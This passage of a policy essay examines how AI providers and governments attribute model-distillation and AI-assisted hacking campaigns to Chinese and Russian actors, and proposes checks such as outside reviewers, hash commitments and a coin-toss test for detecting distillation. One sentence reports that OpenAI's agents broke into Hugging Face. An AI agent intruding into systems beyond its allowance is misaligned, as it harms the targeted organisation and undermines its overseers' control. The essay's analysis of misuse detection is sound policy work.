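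China rejected the accusation the next day. According to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, the Commerce Ministry called it groundless, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It also argued that distillation is common, including among American companies, which partly defends the conduct rather than denying it. CyberScoop adds that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who accuse them of training on copyrighted work. That comparison may weaken the moral complaint, but it doesn't help establish who ran the accounts.

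Both of the US government's major statements came shortly before diplomacy with China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo in April preceded a trip by Donald Trump to Beijing. The September advisory preceded planned talks between Trump and Xi Jinping. The US had also unsealed the 2014 indictment of the Chinese army officers while the two countries were preparing for a summit. Governments often use accusations as leverage, so the timing is weak evidence about whether this one is true, but it is a reason to suspect that diplomacy influenced when the agencies published.

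*Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, by the American privacy group EPIC, similarly argued that everyone involved in the earlier dispute over DeepSeek had incentives to present the company's progress as a violation, whether or not one had occurred. The belief that a violation occurred can influence policy before anyone has tested it.

### Punishing on suspicion

The US government has not yet done much to punish the companies it named. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the advisory as the kind of accusation that comes shortly before governments discuss sanctions. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the American plan announced in April would frighten Chinese laboratories.

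The agencies do recommend a penalty that providers can impose themselves, which is to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers so that the outputs are less useful for training. According to SecureWorld, providers would not tell the suspected accounts, because they could then move elsewhere, but would inform legitimate safety researchers.

The Next Web objects that every mistaken suspicion would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. Such mistakes are a real risk because a company testing Claude on thousands of similar questions can look very much like one copying it. A banned customer can at least appeal, so secretly degrading answers would need a higher standard of proof than a ban, and some independent check on how often the provider suspects customers wrongly.

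### Two hacking campaigns without a government's endorsement

No government appears to have publicly confirmed Anthropic's attribution of either GTG-1002 or GTG-20006. A member of Congress called GTG-1002 a Chinese government attack, but was responding to Anthropic's account rather than reporting an intelligence agency's finding. The US and UK governments have not publicly said that GTG-20006 was the work of Midnight Blizzard.

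The agencies' silence is weak evidence that they disagree. Anthropic says it shared intelligence about the operations in its September report with authorities where appropriate, and those agencies may agree but want to keep watching the group. They may also not want to protest publicly about ordinary espionage, since their own services do it. But Mandiant's accusation in its APT1 report became more credible when prosecutors identified the person behind one of the handles in it, and nobody has publicly identified the person behind "JackPoterz".

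### Agranovich's warning

A company that never looks for spies among its customers avoids the bad headlines that can follow from reporting them. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, raised this problem after Anthropic's September report. Martin quotes his complaint that some coverage would report the misuse of Claude without mentioning that Anthropic had found and stopped it. He warned that companies would stop sharing such findings unless they had an incentive or a legal duty to continue.

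His employer is a provider that would benefit from such incentives, but the argument is good. So far, the companies show little sign of stopping. Anthropic's September report covered seven kinds of misuse, and OpenAI accused Moonshot three weeks later. A more immediate danger is that they will go on publishing only the cases that suit them. Martin notes that Anthropic did not give overall figures for the misuse it detects, so nobody can tell how representative its cases are.

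Legal protection for good-faith reports would make publishing less risky for companies. The American threat-sharing law covers technical indicators, but a company that names a foreign rival may still worry about a defamation suit. Requiring providers to publish would be more even-handed. They could have to report, for example, how many accounts they banned each year for suspected state links and how confident they were about those links.

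A duty like that could backfire, because a provider could keep the number low by not investigating who its customers are. The law could require a minimum effort, but if officials specify how providers must search private conversations, they bring back the surveillance problem and may endanger later prosecutions. Requiring statistics about investigations a provider has already chosen to conduct would be a modest start.

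### Ways to make an accusation checkable

EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends that states show "reasonable transparency" when they accuse one another, while holding some information back. Providers could take several similar steps without publishing their customers' conversations.

Publishing indicators lets other companies look for the same servers and malware, as they could with GTG-20006. The usual objection, that this tells intruders what to replace, is weaker once the provider has banned their accounts, because they already know that somebody found them. Indicators are less useful for distillation, where they would mostly be email addresses and shared proxies, some of which belong to innocent people.

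A victim's confirmation would be better evidence that an intrusion took place. For example, one of the drone companies could confirm that its development kit was taken from its network on the date in Anthropic's records. Victims often refuse to confirm intrusions because they fear lawsuits, losing customers or, in Ukraine's case, helping the enemy assess the damage. This check is unavailable in the distillation dispute because the provider is the victim, the investigator and a competitor of the accused.

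**Outside reviewers** can read records that the provider can't publish. OpenAI used CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations as reviewers after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The reviewer needs to choose which records to examine, because otherwise the provider could show only the accounts that support its conclusion. Customers may object to strangers reading their conversations, although a reviewer could often work with redacted text. The reviewer also depends on the provider for access and perhaps for payment, and could lose both by publishing an unwelcome finding.

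A time-stamped commitment can show that a company reached its conclusion before somebody else published the same one. The company writes down its findings, adds random text so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes a hash of the file. When it later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nothing has changed. If Microsoft and Anthropic had both done this before they exchanged material about the hotel campaign, readers could see whether they had linked it to Midnight Blizzard independently. A commitment doesn't make a finding true. A company could also cheat by committing to several conflicting conclusions and revealing only the one that turned out well, though a public register of every commitment would expose this.

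Distillation allows a stronger version of this, because outsiders can test the model that allegedly resulted. A provider could pick 40 questions that each have two equally good answers, toss a coin for each to decide which answer the suspected accounts will receive, and publish a hash of the list of questions and chosen answers. When the rival's next model appears, the provider would reveal the list, and anyone could put the questions to that model.

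A model that had never learned from those answers would match about 20 of the 40 coin tosses. Because the tosses were random, its chance of matching 34 or more is about 4 in a million, regardless of which answers it tends to give. The agencies already suggest giving suspected distillers alternative correct reasoning, so providers would not need to give anyone a wrong answer.

This test would show that the answers had reached the rival's training data, but not who had collected them, since the rival could have bought the data from a reseller. It would also not show whether the Chinese government was involved. A model might be trained on the chosen answers without learning them, so a score near 20 would not clear its maker.

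**An independent attribution body** is the most ambitious idea. In 2017, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposed a global consortium of technical experts and academics that would investigate major cyber incidents and publish its findings. Governments would not be formal members, so that no state could control the result. Microsoft paid for the study.

An attribution body that excluded governments would be more credible in some countries, but it would lack the intercepts and informants that most often reveal who gave an order. Its experts would probably come from the companies whose claims they had to judge. It could not force a provider to open its records, and an accused state could dismiss its findings as easily as it dismisses the FBI's. A report that took a year would arrive too late for most decisions about how to respond.

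A body that only reviewed providers' evidence, rather than investigating each intrusion from the beginning, would avoid some of these problems. It could examine the evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it supported attribution to an account, a person, an organisation or a state. For GTG-1002, it could have told readers how much weight to give the overlap with earlier Chinese operations.
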